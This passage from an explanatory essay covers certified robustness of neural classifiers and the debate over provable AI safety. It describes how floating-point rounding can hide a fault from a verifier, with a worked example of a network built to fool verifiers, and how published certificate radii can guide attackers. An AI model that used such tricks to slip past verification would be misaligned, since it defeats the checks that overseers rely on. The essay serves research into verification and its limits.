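Randomized smoothing can include these steps because it works for any program that gives an answer. Engineers can add noise to the whole camera frame, run detection, alignment and recognition on every noisy copy, and count a failed detection as a vote for "unknown". The certificate then covers every step after the frame is captured. However, the guarantee is very small per pixel. A high-definition colour frame has about 6.2 million values, so a radius of 1.16 spread evenly over them lets each value change by only about an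 eighth of a brightness step. The guarantee also applies to changes in the captured frame, whereas glasses, lamps and hats change the scene in front of the lens.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat pixels and weights as real numbers. A computer typically stores each value in 32 bits, enough for about seven decimal digits, and rounds after almost every operation. This is called floating-point arithmetic, and in it the order of a sum can matter. Consider

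$$D = 1 + 16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

The exact value is 1. But 16,777,217 has no 32-bit representation, so a computer that adds from left to right rounds it to 16,777,216 and gets $D = 0$, while one that subtracts first gets 1.

Someone could use this to hide a fault in the four-pixel classifier by multiplying its score by $2D - 1$. The factor is 1 in exact arithmetic, so the probe's certificate remains valid, but on a computer that adds from left to right it is $-1$, and the program swaps A and B.

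Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding can invalidate the results of real verifiers. They looked for images that a complete verifier had barely certified. They then found altered images within the certified region that the network classified differently when it ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier returned false proofs.

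Rounding the verifier's lower bounds down and its upper bounds up isn't enough to fix this. The bounds then contain the exact result, but the deployed program doesn't compute the exact result, so its own result may fall outside them. In the example, a verifier that adds from left to right finds that $D$ is between 0 and 2 and doesn't certify the program. One that subtracts first finds exactly 1 and certifies a program that may return the wrong name.

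In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues (2025) built networks that change their answers depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. They argue that bounding what the deployed hardware will output is much harder than bounding the exact output, partly because some hardware does not always add numbers in the same order.

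These failures required a specially built network or a carefully chosen image. For the ordinary four-pixel rule, rounding changes a score of 1.4 by less than a millionth, so a slightly smaller radius would allow for the error. The danger is greater if an untrusted supplier provides the network. A program can avoid rounding altogether by calculating the four-pixel score in integers, because the rule's coefficients and the brightness levels in a camera file are whole numbers.

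### Whether certificates provide security

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, the 2025 position paper by Cullen and colleagues that warned of "security theater", points out that attacked images can have certificates. It also objects that engineers have no clear criteria for choosing between certification methods. For example, without knowing what an attacker can do, it is hard to say whether 70% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 is better than 40% at a radius of 1. Cullen and colleagues also worry that users who hear the word "guaranteed" will expect more protection than they get.

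A published radius can even help an attacker. Anyone who knows that the probe's radius is 0.313 can skip all smaller changes and start searching there. Cullen and colleagues showed in earlier work that attacks that use certificates this way can find smaller successful changes.

Researchers who build certificates can reply that defences without proofs have a poor record. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine such defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partially. No new attack within the certified radius can break a correct certificate.

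This is a good reason to prefer a certificate when the attacker must keep changes to an image file too small to see. An attacker who walks up to an unattended camera wearing printed glasses has no such limit, and in that case the objection from Cullen and colleagues seems right.

### A $1,000 prize for one proved bound

Researchers also disagree about whether proofs can make much more powerful AI systems safe. In a 2021 exchange on the forum LessWrong, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that nobody should deploy a system without proven limits on its behaviour. He argued that checking proofs takes little computation and that AI would soon be able to find them. He added that bounding floating-point calculations with intervals typically only doubles the computation required. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could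 kill everyone, asked what such a theorem would say, and doubted that any theorem about huge arrays of numbers would correspond to safety in the outside world.

In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, offered $1,000 for a proof he considered far easier. It concerned EfficientNet, a standard image network design, trained to recognise at least 99% of MNIST digits. Contestants had to prove, before 2023, the largest possible change in the probability the network gives some digit when the last bit of one pixel changes, which shifts its brightness by a single step. They could choose the weights, but the proof could not involve running the network or doing an equivalent calculation.

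Unlike a certificate for one photograph, the bound has to hold for every pair of such images. This is easy to prove for the four-pixel rule. A brightness step changes the score $s$ by at most $3/255$. If the probability of A is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, its slope is at most $1/4$, so the probability changes by at most 0.003.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound, as one reply pointed out, but probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more is trivial. With softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, the bound falls below 1 only if the constant for the scores is under about 720. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, and even the smallest EfficientNet has dozens of layers. Contestants could have trained an EfficientNet with much smaller constants. Hatfield-Dodds said he would pay for a checkable proof about the actual architecture, provided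 it held for floating-point numbers. He later offered half the prize for any non-trivial bound.

Another commenter, Maxwell, proposed a network that ignores the last bit. Its first layer multiplies each pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1, by $2^{-149}$, the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Brightness levels up to 127 round to zero and higher ones round to $2^{-149}$, which the network then scales up to 1. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing only the last bit can't move a pixel across the boundary. The largest possible change in probability is therefore exactly zero, and the remaining layers should still be able to recognise digits in pure black and white.

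Hatfield-Dodds accepted the assumptions and said he would be happy to pay if the network worked, but he thought the trick had little to do with proofs that matter for safety. The trick depends entirely on rounding, since the first layer would preserve every brightness level in exact arithmetic. Some processors save time by replacing the tiny numbers it relies on with zero. The proof would still hold on those processors, but the network would receive a blank image and could not reach 99% accuracy.

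Maxwell admitted that he had looked for a better proof and failed, and said he would write the code when he had time. Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that nobody would produce the proof by 2025, or a similar one for a GPT-3-class language model by 2040. The discussion contains no record of a finished network, a payment or a settled bet.

The unclaimed prize is only weak evidence that such bounds are infeasible. When someone suggested a published verification method, Hatfield-Dodds thought it came too close to running the network. The same objection could rule out much of the bound propagation that verifiers use. Modern verifiers have settled many tasks on networks with millions of parameters, but usually for small changes to a single image.

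A third reply rejected the test itself, on the grounds that safety theorems would not be about particular networks and collections of images. They would start from assumptions about the world, such as simple physical laws, and about people, such as approximate rationality. Hatfield-Dodds apologised for seeming to dismiss all uses of proof. He agreed that being able to state theorems about advanced AI was necessary, but thought it was nowhere near sufficient, because realistic assumptions about people are so hard to formalise. He had observed in his original comment that recognising the people in a collection of atoms lies outside any proof system, which is also the difficulty with "all images of A".

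He later made a similar wager with Ben Goldhaber, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would soon produce a provably unpickable lock. *What's the deal with evals*, a collection of short posts including newsletters on provable safety, outlines what Goldhaber would need. Someone has to model the physics of the lock, prove that only the key's movements can open it in that model, and then manufacture it. The first step is the riskiest, because most of the later work is wasted if the model is too coarse.

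### World models and moonrises

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that building machines to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path to safely controlled artificial general intelligence. They expected this to become feasible soon with the help of AI that finds proofs and analyses neural networks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of approaches that, according to Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), includes the earlier proposal.

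*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in the model. The four-pixel classifier has a small version of each: a model of two people in limited shadow, the requirement that the program return the right name, and the earlier proof that it does. The proof applies to a real door only if the lighting there matches the model.

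Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof concerns symbols, and that no existing machine comes with a proof about its effects on the physical world. Engineers verified landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, but he cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions. He also asks how the owner of a machine could know that it is the one described in the proof. A customer of a face recognition service that runs on someone else's computers cannot inspect the network or the hardware.

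Omohundro has defended the narrower aim of designing a system from the start so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break specified criteria, such as keeping cryptographic keys secret. This avoids proving something about an arbitrary network, and secret keys are much easier to define than faces. *What's the deal with evals* agrees with many of Dickson's points, but treats proofs as one layer of protection among several and values them mainly for securing infrastructure.

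*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes using neural networks to write verified programs instead of deploying the networks themselves. It reports that AI succeeded at writing such programs 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The approach suits tasks with a clear specification, which face recognition lacks.

John Wentworth's essay *The Moonrise Problem* discusses a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American radar station in Greenland reported a large missile attack after its radar picked up reflections from the rising moon. Proving that the software met its specification would not have helped, because engineers who forgot the moon when writing the program would also have forgotten it when writing the specification.

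Wentworth nevertheless thinks that a proof of robust correctness is possible in principle. He imagines a learned model that predicts many kinds of data, from radar readings to newspaper headlines, and assumes that it predicts well even in new situations. Somewhere inside, it would represent whether a nuclear exchange has begun. Mathematicians would then have to prove two things:

- The pattern behind that representation is real, so that any better model must agree with it wherever it has predicted correctly.
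- A wide range of predictors, ideally including human brains, would represent the same thing separately from everything else.

Nobody has such a proof, and Wentworth presents the list as a tentative example. He also acknowledges that a concept can stop fitting the world. For example, if manufacturers started building every kind of vehicle between a car and a truck, the two labels would no longer make sense for new vehicles. He expects the system to be able to detect this and ask a human.

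For a door camera, the extra data may be the most useful part of the idea. A and B can produce the same image, but they are less likely to do so while also carrying the same phone and arriving at the same time. More sensors would make them easier to tell apart, although a proof would then depend on assumptions about phones and arrival times as well as lamps.

### Standards, law and another meaning of "certified"

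In regulation, certification means that an assessor has checked a product or organisation against a list of requirements. It need not involve a mathematical proof. The closest link between this meaning and the mathematical one is ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard published in 2023. It describes how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but sets no minimum radius for a face recognition system.

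Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions, and their security measures must, where appropriate, address inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not require a proof. The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, but not systems that only confirm a claimed identity.

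These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) put their own system through such an assessment. The system reads emotions from faces for an art installation, in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and covered two of the catalogue's six areas, reliability and fairness.

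The original network chose between four emotions with 54% accuracy and an average confidence of only 27%, barely above the 25% of a uniform guess. The low confidence was not visible from the accuracy alone. Autischer and colleagues enlarged the network, added training images, and labelled them by apparent gender, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their target of 60%, and average confidence rose to 79%. They count the higher confidence as an improvement, but if both averages cover the same images, the network is now overconfident.

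Robustness here meant test accuracy on images that software had altered, not a certified guarantee. The network was right on more than 66% of images with artificial head coverings and strands of hair, and on 55% of blurred images.

The system met the catalogue's criteria in both areas, but Autischer and colleagues stress that this does not make it compliant with the AI Act. The catalogue is not one of the harmonised European standards that would give a product the presumption of conformity, and those standards were still incomplete. The result also depends on the intended use. Accuracy for people over 70 was only 46%, which the researchers accepted because the installation was not mainly for that age group. They note that other uses would require a solution to this problem before certification.
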